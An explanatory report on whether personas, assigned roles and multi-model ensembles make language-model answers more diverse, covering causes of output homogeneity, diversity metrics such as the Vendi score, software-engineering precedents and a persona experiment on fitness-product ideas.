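# Personas, assigned roles and multi-model ensembles as ways to diversify AI answers

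## What are personas, assigned roles and multi-model ensembles meant to add?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, tend to give much the same answers each time someone asks the same open question. Personas, assigned roles and multi-model ensembles are common ways to get more varied answers. A persona is a description of a person that the user puts in the prompt, with an instruction to answer from that person's standpoint. An assigned role is a persona chosen for its function in the task: a stakeholder whom the outcome affects, an expert on the matter or an adversary who looks for faults. In a multi-model ensemble, the user asks several different language models the same question, then pools their answers, merges them or puts them to a vote.

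A plain prompt asking what could go wrong with hospital triage software, which ranks arriving patients by urgency, would probably produce a competent list of risks. The software could miss a severe case or work worse for groups that are rare in its training data, staff could trust it too much, the network could go down, and records could leak. Repeating the prompt would produce most of the same risks in different words.

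A

 persona of a patient, say a 71-year-old who calls his chest pain indigestion because he doesn't like to make a fuss, might ideally raise risks that patients would notice, such as a symptom form that accepts their descriptions without question, or no way to report getting worse after check-in. A security attacker persona should raise abuse, such as people learning which phrases move them up the queue, a flood of fake arrivals, or a tampered feed from the blood-pressure cuffs. A user can choose a persona to address a known gap, but it's harder to predict what a second model would add to the plain list. Its developers used somewhat different text and different raters, so it may rank some risk higher that the first model left off, perhaps scores that drift after the hospital changes its thermometers.

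These are only expected benefits. The plain prompt might have produced the patient's points as items nine to fifteen if someone had asked for fifteen items. A fair test therefore needs an equal-budget baseline, which means running the plain prompt as many times and at the same length as the method under test.

### Why one model's answers are narrow

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

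P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

Asking a model the same question again draws from the same distribution, so answers repeat if a few of them hold most of the probability. *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper on restoring diversity through prompting, gives an extreme example in which five requests for a joke about coffee all return the same pun about a coffee that got mugged. That joke would need about 87 percent of the probability to have an even chance of coming up all five times. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) reports that raising the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities at each step, does not close the gap between model and human diversity.

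Part of the proposed explanation for similar AI answers is that models learn from pooled text, whereas human knowledge is spread across separate people. A birdwatcher thinking up fitness products might propose a hiking app that follows the seasonal migration, while a sedentary software engineer would propose something else. A model trained to predict everyone's text learns the aggregate, and every new session starts from it.

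This argument has a gap, because pooling many people's texts need not by itself reduce diversity. Drawing once from a faithful mixture of a million people's texts is the same as picking one of those people at random and drawing from their texts. That would give plenty of between-session diversity, which is how much separate runs differ from each other.

The evidence points to later training as the main cause of the lost diversity. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a copy from each training stage. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. By the Vendi score, an effective number of distinct items in a set, the base model (trained only to predict text) gave about 3.4 different answers out of 16, and the finished models gave about 1.8. The true drop may be larger, because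 they sampled the base model at a lower temperature than its developers recommend. The loss was in content. On creative writing, one finished model used much more varied wording than the base model, but its stories were more alike in meaning.

Why would later training do this? After the base stage, developers tune the model towards answers that human raters prefer, and *Verbalized Sampling* argues that raters have a taste for typical text. Leaving out a noise term, it writes the rating as

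reward = true quality + α · log P_base(answer | question)

where P_base is the base model's probability, standing in for how familiar the text is, and α measures the raters' taste for familiarity. Tuning on that reward has a known best solution:

P_tuned(answer | question) ∝ P_base(answer | question)^γ · exp(true quality / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Here β is how strongly training keeps the model close to its base version. When many answers are equally good, as with jokes, the quality term drops out and only the power γ remains. For example, a γ of 5 turns odds of 3 to 2 between two jokes into about 7.6 to 1.

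To check that α is above zero, the paper compares helpfulness scores within 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt that raters had scored as equally correct. The more probable response tended to score higher, with α at 0.57 under one base model and 0.65 under another. But equally correct responses can still differ in clarity, and clear prose is more predictable, so some of that α may reflect a reasonable preference for clarity.

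Raters can't be the only cause either. In the Olmo 3 version built for step-by-step reasoning, Karouzos and colleagues found that 62 percent of the base model's diversity of meaning was lost while the model learned to imitate worked solutions from two teacher models, before any preference training. Preference training then removed another 4 percent. In the general-purpose version, which learned from a broader mix of sources, the corresponding losses were 38 and 23 percent. Imitating a narrow source also reduces a model's diversity, though the two teachers had presumably gone through preference training themselves, so raters may still have contributed indirectly.

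The remaining cause arises within a single run, because each token depends on everything already in the context, including the model's own earlier ideas. Deng and colleagues compare this with fixation in human brainstorming. If the first fitness idea is a smart device with progress tracking, the next ideas tend to be sensors with analytics as well. This limits within-session diversity, or how much the ideas in one run vary. On their account, a persona may reduce it further, because the persona stays in the context and influences every idea.

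### What a persona changes, and what a second model changes

A persona adds a condition to the distribution the model samples from, making it P(answer | question, persona), while the model and the question stay the same. Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) use this notation in *Breaking Homogeneity* and treat a plain prompt as one with an empty persona.

A persona, assigned role or ensemble may only change how often answers appear that the plain model would give anyway. Suppose a triage risk turns up in one plain run out of twenty. Sixty plain runs then have a 95 percent chance of producing it at least once, so a persona that makes it common saves only some computing and reading. If the risk turns up in one plain run out of 100,000, sixty runs have a 0.06 percent chance of finding it, and a persona that raises its frequency to one in twenty finds something that a practical number of plain runs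 would almost certainly miss. The difference between these cases is one of degree, since hardly any answer has a probability of exactly zero, which is why it matters so much to compare these methods with repeated plain runs on the same budget.

Moon and colleagues hypothesize, more ambitiously, that personas bring out answers that would otherwise stay inactive. This can work only if the model still has such answers after the narrowing described above. *Verbalized Sampling* gives reason for optimism. It asks the model for several answers along with their probabilities, and reports recovering 66.8 percent of the base model's diversity in creative writing by prompting alone. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning after training has ended. However, their inference-time test was to switch off step-by-step reasoning, which recovered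 almost no diversity. They did not test personas, so their conclusion is broader than their evidence.

For a language model, Deng and colleagues write, a persona is "a sampling cue, not a transfer of human cognitive ability". The patient persona steers the model towards training text by and about such patients. If those patients rarely wrote anything down, and others rarely wrote about them, the model has little to draw on. Deng and colleagues therefore predicted that randomly chosen ordinary people would make better personas than Steve Jobs and Elon Musk, whose names appear together so often that they steer the model towards similar text. Personas with different descriptions don't guarantee different answers either. Moon and colleagues don't assume that they do, and persona collapse, where many personas yield a few similar groups of answers, is a known failure.

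An ensemble puts the same question to a different model, which changes the distribution of answers from P_A(answer | question) to P_B(answer | question). This can add variety where the two developers' data, raters or methods differ, but those differences may be small. Karouzos and colleagues cite the "artificial hivemind" work by Jiang and colleagues, which found highly similar outputs across many model families.

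### Coverage, accuracy and simulation

People who ask for "diverse answers" can want quite different things, and a method that serves one purpose may damage another.

Someone reviewing the triage system wants coverage. Coverage is the share of the relevant ideas, considerations or viewpoints that the set of answers contains, judged against a stated reference such as a list of known risks. If only one of sixty runs mentions the relabelled chest pain, the set still covers that risk. Coverage differs from spread, which is how far apart the answers are from each other. A set of sixty outlandish risks has a large spread but may still omit the network failure.

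On a question with one right answer, such as a dosage calculation, the aim is accuracy. Variety then helps only if it keeps the errors from coinciding, so that a majority vote can outweigh them. The same vote harms coverage, because it discards the points that only one persona raised. Some of the narrowing that hurts coverage is welcome when the aim is accuracy, because it removes wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 83 percent of the diversity loss remained on a test of following formatting instructions, but only 38 percent remained on a set of short programming tasks. Most of the diversity lost on the programming tasks had come from wrong programs.

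Another use is simulation, where a researcher wants the answers to match the distribution of answers in a real population, for instance to pilot a survey. Too much variety is then as much of an error as too little. A persona that produces a striking point almost no real patient would raise improves coverage but makes the simulation less accurate. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) measures both errors by training small models on samples from an artificial language and comparing the variety of their output with that of the language. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) had already cautioned social scientists that gpt-3.5-turbo, when instructed to speak as a member of some demographic group, would not necessarily give samples as accurate as those from the older GPT-2 or GPT-3.

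For open questions like the triage one, coverage matters most, so the rest of this report is mainly about coverage. Evidence on accuracy and simulation is included where it is relevant to coverage.

### The human and software forerunners

Software engineers tried both ideas on people decades ago. The forerunner of the assigned role is perspective-based reading, in which each reviewer reads a requirements document as a particular user of it would. Basili, Green and colleagues, in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, tested it on professional developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. One reviewer read as a tester, one as a designer and one as an end user. The researchers hoped that the three together would find more of the planted defects than three people reading in their usual way.

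The reviewers worked alone, and Basili and colleagues then combined their findings to simulate teams of three. In the main run in 1995, perspective teams found 62.4 percent of the defects in documents about a cash machine and a parking garage, compared with 48.2 percent for teams using the usual method. On NASA's own flight documents, the figures were 85.3 and 79.3 percent. Both differences were statistically significant, but in the pilot a year earlier neither difference was significant at the 5 percent level.

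Perhaps not much of this gain came from the difference between the perspectives. On the cash machine and parking garage documents, individual reviewers also improved, from finding 24.6 percent of the defects to 32.1 percent, a relative gain of 30 percent, compared with 29 percent for the teams. Practice may account for some of the gain, because everyone used the usual method on the first day and the new one on the second. Each perspective also came with a procedure. The tester had to write test cases for every requirement, the designer a high-level design, and the user a manual. A prompt that begins "you are a software tester" doesn't include that work.

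In *Are the perspectives really different?*, Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000) tested whether people who read from different perspectives find different defects. They assigned 30 graduate students to three perspectives, ten to each, and found no significant difference in which defects the groups covered. Their simulations suggested that 30 people were enough to detect a fairly small difference. They concluded that combining perspectives may give no better coverage than the same amount of reading from one. Sceptics make the same case against AI personas more than twenty years later.

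The ensemble's forerunner is N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and the majority output is used. The method aims for accuracy, and its promised reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But 1,255 inputs caused more than one version to fail. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to a recalculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via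 N-version programming?* (2026).

The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true once the computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, handled an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programmers from both universities, so attending different universities didn't prevent shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are simply harder, so different programmers make mistakes there. They claimed only that N-version programming may improve reliability less than the independence calculation predicts, not that it is useless.

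*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers, using the original specification. Two or more of the 48 accepted programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Voting still helped a good deal, reducing the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. A broader test, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller benefit from voting. Over 224 programming problems and twelve models, a vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs in a vote came from the same model,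 that share fell below 30 percent.

Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson had looked for this in their own experiment and did not think the specification was to blame, so the matter is open for programs. In the triage system, the closest equivalent to a specification is the question. Every persona and model in the pool gets the same one, and if it describes patients who walk in, the attacker persona, the patient persona and a second model may all overlook patients who arrive by ambulance.

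## How can one tell a new idea from a reworded one?

Suppose the plain prompt about the triage software gives the risk "deterioration after the first assessment may go undetected", and the patient persona gives "I could get worse in the waiting room and nobody would know". These are the same risk, though they share almost no words. "Staff may trust the score too much" and "staff may trust the score too little" differ by one word but are separate risks with opposite remedies. A good measure of diversity would count one idea in the first pair and two in the second. Researchers mostly try to do this by comparing embeddings of the answers or by sorting the answers into content categories and counting the categories.

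### Distances between embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, that represents a text. A separate model called an encoder computes it, and the encoder's developers train it so that texts with similar content and wording lie close together. The usual way to compare two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, which stands for texts that have nothing to do with each other. One minus the cosine is the cosine distance. Averaging it over all pairs of n answers gives the mean pairwise distance:

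D = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ (1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)), summed over all pairs i < j

*Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a test of marketing ideas, computes this from ten answers per prompt for each model. It also measures how far apart two models are by comparing their answers.

An average distance like this does not show how the answers are grouped. If ten answers consist of five copies of one idea and five of an unrelated one, 25 of the 45 pairs have a distance of 1 and the other 20 have a distance of 0, so the mean is 0.56. Ten different answers, each 0.56 from every other, have the same mean.

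### The Vendi score

The Vendi score distinguishes those two sets. Friedman and Dieng adapted it from ecology in *The Vendi Score* (2022). A standard measure of diversity in ecology is the exponential of the entropy of the species distribution. A forest with four equally common species scores 4, and one where nearly every tree is a spruce scores a little over 1.

An ecologist knows which species each tree belongs to. Answers don't come with a species label, so the Vendi score uses only the similarities between them. These go into a table K with n rows and n columns, with 1s on the diagonal because every answer is identical to itself. Dividing K by n and taking the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ gives n numbers that are never negative and add up to 1, so they can stand in for the species shares:

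Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Each eigenvalue is roughly the share of the set that lies along one independent direction. The score runs from 1, when all the answers are identical, to n, when no two have anything in common.

For example, take five answers where every pair has a similarity of 0.8. Each row of K adds up to 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, which is the largest eigenvalue of K, and the other four are 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Dividing by 5 gives 0.84 and four times 0.04. The entropy is then

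−0.84 ln 0.84 − 4 × 0.04 ln 0.04 ≈ 0.146 + 0.515 = 0.661

and exp(0.661) is about 1.9. By this measure, the five answers amount to about 1.9 distinct ones. In the earlier example, the two groups of copies score exactly 2 and the ten equally spaced answers score 6.

I wouldn't do to read "1.9 ideas" literally, though.

The score depends on choices that have little to do with the answers. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends it to a family of ecological indices, the Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to rare species. The order-2 index, 1/Σλᵢ², gives the same five answers a score of 1.4.

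The encoder can matter even more. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of AI agents write research proposals, then scored the same proposals with two encoders. The most varied type of group got a Vendi score of 8.08 with one encoder and 5.85 with the other. Vendi scores are therefore useful for comparing sets measured in the same way, but much less useful as a count of ideas.

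### How embeddings mislead

In Deng and colleagues' experiment on fitness products, one person suggested eating more fruit and vegetables daily to strengthen the body, and another suggested eating plenty of fruit every day, naming apples, oranges, bananas and cherries. The cosine similarity of these two ideas was only 0.37. A language model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71, largely because both descriptions included sensors, tracking and a companion app.

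The score for the two fruit ideas is plainly wrong. The score for the kettlebell and the jump rope is more debatable, since a company that already sells one gadget with sensors and an app may not see the second as much of a new idea. Adjusting the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because one low enough to merge the two fruit ideas would also merge the kettlebell with the jump rope.

Deng and colleagues worry that this bias makes people look too diverse compared with models, because people phrase the same idea in many ways while a model phrases different ideas in the same way. When personas are compared with a plain prompt, the bias probably favours the personas, because a persona changes the tone and vocabulary of an answer whether or not it changes the content.

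*emb-diversity* (2026), which presents a software tool for measuring diversity, compares about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics, using one encoder for meaning and another for style. The mean pairwise distance in meaning was nearly the same for people (0.825) and models (0.824), but the distance in style was much larger for people (0.348) than for models (0.089). Because both sets covered the same list of topics, differences between topics could account for most of the distance in meaning, and the models' essays on any single topic could still be more alike than people's.

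*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) points out that general-purpose encoders mix meaning and style. It adds that researchers can pick from millions of embedding models to find one that suits their hypothesis. Its solution is to fix several measures in advance.

Text length can also distort comparisons between embeddings. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) cites two recent papers that found that longer texts are closer together in embedding space. It also cites evidence that word frequency distorts cosine similarity and that a few dimensions of the embedding can dominate it. If a persona makes the model write shorter answers, they may score as more varied on this measure without containing anything new.

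Still, diversity rankings often stay the same when the encoder changes. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) tested whether rephrasing a prompt changes the diversity of the answers, using two encoders. Each of five new phrasings scored higher for diversity than the original in 80 to 92 percent of 108 comparisons with the first encoder, and in 82 to 96 percent with the second. This agreement suggests that the result doesn't depend on the quirks of a single encoder, but it doesn't rule out flaws that encoders share, such as sensitivity to wording and length.

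Close rankings are less stable. Chen and colleagues write that their five types of group ranked in the same order under both encoders, but their table shows a small exception. Groups of mixed seniority scored higher than groups without roles under the first encoder (6.08 to 5.57) but slightly lower under the second (4.13 to 4.14). On mean pairwise distance, groups without roles ranked higher under both encoders.

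### Counting categories instead

In their main analysis, Deng and colleagues sort ideas into categories instead of using embeddings. They assign each idea one of nine industry contexts (such as strength or recovery), one of nine psychological needs (such as convenience or fun) and one of ten product forms (such as an app or a wearable), which gives 810 possible combinations. A portable dumbbell set for holidays, for example, is classed as strength, convenience and traditional equipment.

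To build the scheme, the researchers had a language model label every idea without preset categories, which produced 49, 106 and 37 labels on the three dimensions. The model merged these into 21 themes, and the researchers then split, merged and added themes by hand until they had 28. A second model then gave every idea one category per dimension.

They report three numbers for each set of ideas: how many of the 28 categories it covers, how many combinations of categories it covers, and the average number of dimensions on which two of its ideas differ. For example, a set might contain a coaching subscription for cardio and smart equipment for strength, both serving the need for progress. Together these ideas cover five categories and two combinations, and they differ on two of the three dimensions.

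This largely solves the fruit problem, because phrasing no longer counts for much. The kettlebell and the jump rope would presumably differ only in industry context (strength versus cardio). They would then count as two combinations but differ on only one of three dimensions, so the category scheme may not be far from the embedding's 0.71 here.

The size of the gap between people and a plainly prompted model can depend on the measure. Deng and colleagues compared the two on five measures, using the same 100 random draws of ten participants, and standardized the gaps so that they could be compared across measures. The three category measures gave gaps of 5.0 to 6.8. An embedding measure based on each idea's similarity to the average of the others gave 16.4, but another embedding measure, which links ideas with a similarity above 0.80 and counts the resulting groups, gave only 4.6.

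The evidence that embeddings exaggerate the human lead in diversity comes from only one of the two embedding measures, and Deng and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't establish a true gap. Both embedding measures and the categories ranked the plain prompt as the least diverse of the model conditions and personas combined with step-by-step prompting as the most diverse.

Sorting ideas into categories has its own weaknesses. Two models that sorted the same ideas agreed on 76.9 percent of the labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). That is decent, but it leaves plenty of room for error on individual ideas. Two quite different inventions can also share a combination of categories, and then the second adds nothing to the count. The scheme has no "other" category, and the researchers dropped ideas that the model failed to place, up to 34 out of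 990 in a condition, which may well include the strangest ones.

Keeping these unclassifiable answers causes a different problem. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* found that their share rose under the new phrasings, but it couldn't tell whether they were many small new ideas or one-off variation. Each subject also needs its own category scheme. For the triage software, the dimensions might be who gets hurt, what fails and when in the visit it happens.

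### Do people agree with the scores?

Chen and colleagues checked their measures against human judgement. Five PhD students in AI each looked at 100 pairs of proposal sets, without knowing which type of group had written them, and said which set in each pair had the more diverse research ideas. The Vendi score agreed with the majority in 87 percent of cases and mean pairwise distance in 81 percent. A third measure, one minus the average similarity of each proposal to the group's mean embedding, agreed in 82 percent.

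Guessing would give 50 percent, so this is good evidence that embeddings pick up something experts recognise as diversity. It is weaker evidence of which measure is best. If all five students judged the same 100 pairs, as a majority vote suggests, the Vendi score's lead over mean pairwise distance is six pairs.

The conditions were also favourable, because every proposal had to follow the same template, with a title, a motivation, a hypothesis and a sketch of the method, so that formatting and length would not distort the embeddings. Personas answering freely, one in clinical prose and another in slang, would be a harder test. The students only ranked sets, so the 87 percent figure supports claims that one set is more diverse than another, but not claims about how many ideas a set contains.

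Measures based on wording alone do worse. They typically count how many n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) repeat. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compares ways of getting varied creative writing from one model. In its tests, n-gram measures were already close to their maximum for sets of texts that a language-model judge scored 2 or 3 out of 5 for diversity, while embedding distance kept rising across all five levels. The three kinds of measure agreed only moderately, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.67.

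In Chen and colleagues' data, groups of experts from different fields produced less varied content than groups without roles, but in more varied wording. Their Vendi score was the lowest of all, at 4.65 compared with 5.57 for groups without roles, while they scored higher on a measure of distinct three-word sequences, at 0.73 compared with 0.64. Anyone who had counted only word sequences would have concluded that the expert roles increased diversity.

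Human ratings aren't a perfect reference either. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), three people rated sets of five stories for quality and diversity. Stories from one training method averaged only 1.8 out of 5 for quality, and compared with the other methods, it did worse on human ratings of diversity than on automatic ones. The paper suggests that people hesitate to call a set diverse when its stories are bad.

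### Spread without new coverage

Even a perfect measure of spread would leave open whether the personas caused it. Answers vary from run to run anyway, and a set of persona answers contains that ordinary variation too. Moon and colleagues therefore calculate the separation:

separation = mean distance between answers from different personas − mean distance between answers from the same persona

Separation is the average distance between answers from different personas minus the average distance between repeated answers from one persona. If those distances are 0.15 and 0.08, the separation is 0.07. A separation of zero would mean that switching persona changes the answer no more than asking the same persona again does. On Infinity-Chat, a set of open-ended questions, Moon and colleagues found a separation of 0.068 for randomly chosen personas and 0.126 for personas they had evolved to be unlike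 each other.

A persona can get a high separation through style alone. A pirate who lists the usual triage risks in pirate talk would be well separated from a nurse who lists the same ones. Sorting the answers by meaning first removes this problem, and then entropy can do the same job as distance. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) uses entropy over classes of ideas, known as semantic entropy, for this reason. The entropy of the pooled answers splits exactly into two parts:

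H(answer) = H(answer | persona) + I(answer; persona)

The first part is the average entropy within a persona. The second is the information the persona carries about the answer, which is zero if all personas answer alike.

Suppose there are four considerations, and each answer names one of them. Persona A names them with probabilities (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and persona B with (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1). Each persona alone has an entropy of 1.36 bits. Pooling them in equal parts gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1), with an entropy of 1.72 bits. The difference, about 0.37 bits, is how much information the persona gives about the answer. Pooling spreads the answers more evenly, but it adds no new consideration, because each persona could already name all four.

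Pooling answers from the two personas helps a little when there are few answers. Ten answers from persona A would name 2.95 of the four considerations on average, while five from each persona would name 3.30. With fifty answers, the averages are 3.98 and 3.99, so asking one persona more often would have done just as well.

If a third persona supplies only one answer in a hundred but always names a fifth consideration, such as patients who arrive by ambulance, the entropy rises by 0.06 bits. That is a sixth of what the first pooling added, but it is more useful to someone reviewing the triage system because the answers now cover something new.

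The aims of coverage and distance can also conflict when someone chooses the personas. Moon and colleagues selected five personas from a fixed pool in two ways. When the five were chosen to represent the pool, 90.1 percent of the pool was within a set distance of at least one of them. When they were chosen to be as far apart as possible, only 0.5 percent was within that distance, although the closest two were twice as far apart as in the first selection. Pairing models with very different answers can expand coverage of the idea space, as *Creativity Benchmark* suggests, but the distance between the answers doesn't show that coverage has expanded.

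Measuring coverage directly requires a reference list of considerations, and the simplest way to build one is to pool everything the methods produced. Such a list can show whether personas found more than the plain prompt did, but finding what every method missed requires other techniques.

### What a fair test needs

The first step is an equal-budget baseline, with the same number of answers from each method, because nearly every count grows with the number of answers. Sixty answers will usually cover more categories than twenty, and a Vendi score can never exceed the number of answers. Deng and colleagues had only 83 participants in one group, so they cut the other groups to 83 before comparing totals. Moon and colleagues collected the same number of responses in every condition.

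Comparing equal numbers of answers isn't enough if the answers differ in length. In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) gave two models 100 creative-writing prompts with and without personas. In some conditions, they also told the models to write no more words than a person had written for the same prompt, rounded up to the nearest ten. They scored the answers on n-gram diversity, which rises when fewer word sequences repeat.

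For Llama-3.3-70B, the score was 2.87 without a persona and 2.84 with a detailed one. With the length limit, both rose to 3.08. For the larger DeepSeek-V3, a persona raised the score from 3.15 to 3.26, but the length limit alone raised it to 3.32. Comparing short persona answers with long plain ones could easily have made the effect of the length limit look like an effect of the personas.

When the outcome is a count of risks, longer answers raise the score instead. A model given a persona that makes it write twice as much will list more risks, but it would also list more if a plain prompt asked for twice as many.

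The test also needs a check on validity and quality, since nonsense is very diverse. Deng and colleagues reported no diversity scores for output at a temperature of 2.0 because the text was often incoherent or garbled and they couldn't sort it into categories reliably. Moon and colleagues report validity and usefulness alongside diversity. When their evolved personas were used to find unusual uses for everyday objects, 98.5 percent of the answers were valid, and the usefulness rating fell from 4.30 to 4.08. For the triage question, the check should remove risks that are impossible or off the subject but keep those that are merely unusual, because the personas are meant to produce them.

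Finally, someone has to split each answer into single risks, shuffle the risks from all the conditions together, and merge those that mean the same thing, without knowing which prompt produced which, before counting them. Otherwise, a risk that other prompts also raised is counted as the patient persona's new idea just because it is worded as "nobody would know if I got worse."

Even then, another batch of plain runs would have produced some of the persona-only items by chance. Suppose there are twenty rare risks, each with a 1-in-60 chance of appearing in any plain run. A batch of sixty plain runs has a 64 percent chance of finding each risk, so a second batch would find, on average, between four and five that the first missed. If sixty persona runs also add five such risks, the personas have done no better than a second plain batch would. Running a second plain batch of the same size shows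 how many "new" items to expect from repetition alone.

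## Do personas widen the range of ideas a model produces?

Personas greatly widen the range of product ideas a model produces, and running the plain prompt for longer would probably not have closed the gap. The best evidence is the fitness-product experiment by Deng and colleagues, because it compares equal numbers of ideas and counts categories of content instead of differences in wording. Gains in other experiments were much smaller, some close to zero.

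### The fitness-product experiment

Deng and colleagues recruited 121 people online and asked each for ten fitness-product ideas, one at a time. They excluded anyone who spent more than a tenth of the session on other screens, because those people might have been consulting a chatbot. This left 99 participants. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then did the same task in 99 separate sessions per condition. Like the participants, it gave one idea at a time with its earlier ideas in view.

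Each session used no persona, the persona of a fitness entrepreneur, or a randomly drawn persona. The researchers compiled a list of 99 entrepreneurs with ChatGPT's help, including the founders of Peloton, Lululemon and Gymshark. The random personas came from PersonaHub, a large public collection of machine-written character descriptions. Deng and colleagues call them "ordinary" only in the sense that nobody picked them for their creativity. They include a retired politician who campaigned for library funding and a dairy farmer who hosts farm tours, but also a hospital chief executive and a quantum physicist with doubts about biology.

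Each condition produced 990 ideas. Out of 810 possible combinations of categories, the plain prompt covered 89, the founder personas 164, the random personas 208 and the people also 208. The number of individual categories covered varied much less, from 23 with the plain prompt to 27 with either kind of persona and 28 for the people. So the personas mostly combined product forms, needs and fitness goals that the plain prompt also used, but in ways that the plain prompt did not.

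Judging by the paper's numbers, running the plain prompt more times would probably not have reached 208 combinations. The first 83 plain sessions covered 85 combinations, and the remaining 16, with 160 more ideas, added only four. At that pace the plain prompt would need about 476 further sessions to reach 208, and the pace would presumably keep falling. The random personas gained 18 combinations over their last 16 sessions. Raising the temperature to 1.5 brought the plain prompt to only 97 combinations.

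The experiment doesn't show whether the extra ideas were any good, because Deng and colleagues didn't rate usefulness or feasibility. They list the link between diversity and quality as an open question.

### Where a session starts and how it narrows

Deng and colleagues explain their results by two mechanisms and measure each one separately.

To measure how varied the starting points are, the researchers take only the first idea from each session, draw groups of ten sessions, and count the categories that each group's first ideas cover. Ten identical ideas would cover three categories. The plain prompt averaged 8.7, the founders 12.3, the random personas 14.1 and the people 14.3. Giving each session its own random persona made the starting points nearly as varied as people's.

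To measure how a session narrows, they count the cumulative number of categories covered after each of its ten ideas and fit a straight line to the counts. The slope is roughly the number of new categories each further idea adds, with a maximum of three. It was 1.023 for plain sessions and 1.020 for people, so GPT-4o narrowed about as much as a person did on this task. With random personas the slope fell to 0.875, which means about 7.9 new categories over the nine ideas after the first, instead of 9.2.

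Each persona session produces a narrower range of ideas than a plain session because the persona stays in the context. For example, one of the random personas is a college student who enjoys Zumba, and a session that starts from her may well keep coming back to dance. But the persona sessions start from such different points that together they produce a much wider range of ideas than plain sessions do.

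A fixed budget therefore probably yields more variety when it is spread over many personas with a few ideas each than over a few personas with many ideas each. Deng and colleagues didn't test that split. But ten first ideas from ten random personas fell into 9.5 different combinations on average, compared with 6.0 for ten plain sessions, so personas clearly make first ideas more varied.

### Famous founders or random strangers?

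Deng and colleagues predicted that famous names would lead the model to produce similar text, and in GPT-4o the founders did produce a narrower set of ideas than the random personas. I'd be wary of attributing this to fame, because nearly all the founders work in or around the fitness industry, while the random personas come from many fields. Many of the founders' descriptions also name a product, such as a sleep-tracking ring or a connected exercise bike, which gives the model an obvious first idea. To separate the effect of fame from that of a shared industry, researchers would need to test 99 unknown gym managers or 99 celebrities from many fields.

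The lead of the random personas also shrinks in newer models. Deng and colleagues repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| | No persona | Founders | Random personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations, GPT-4o | 89 | 164 | 208 |
| Combinations, GPT-5.6 Sol | 68 | 172 | 198 |
| Combinations, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 196 | 215 |
| First-idea categories, GPT-4o | 8.71 | 12.32 | 14.05 |
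| First-idea categories, GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.22 | 12.99 | 13.05 |
| First-idea categories, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.14 | 14.11 | 14.11 |
| Slope, GPT-4o | 1.023 | 0.985 | 0.875 |
| Slope, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.992 | 0.815 | 0.816 |
| Slope, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.895 | 0.641 | 0.680 |

In both newer models, the founders start about as far apart as the random personas, and their sessions narrow at least as much. Deng and colleagues tentatively suggest that newer models follow any kind of persona instruction more closely.

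For GPT-5.6 Sol, the remaining gap of 26 combinations may be due to chance. When the researchers shuffled sessions between the two conditions to see how often a gap that large would arise, they got a p-value of 0.07. Most of the paper's p-values are far smaller, but they don't mean much because they come from comparing 100 random draws of ten sessions per condition. Taking more draws would lower them further without adding any new sessions.

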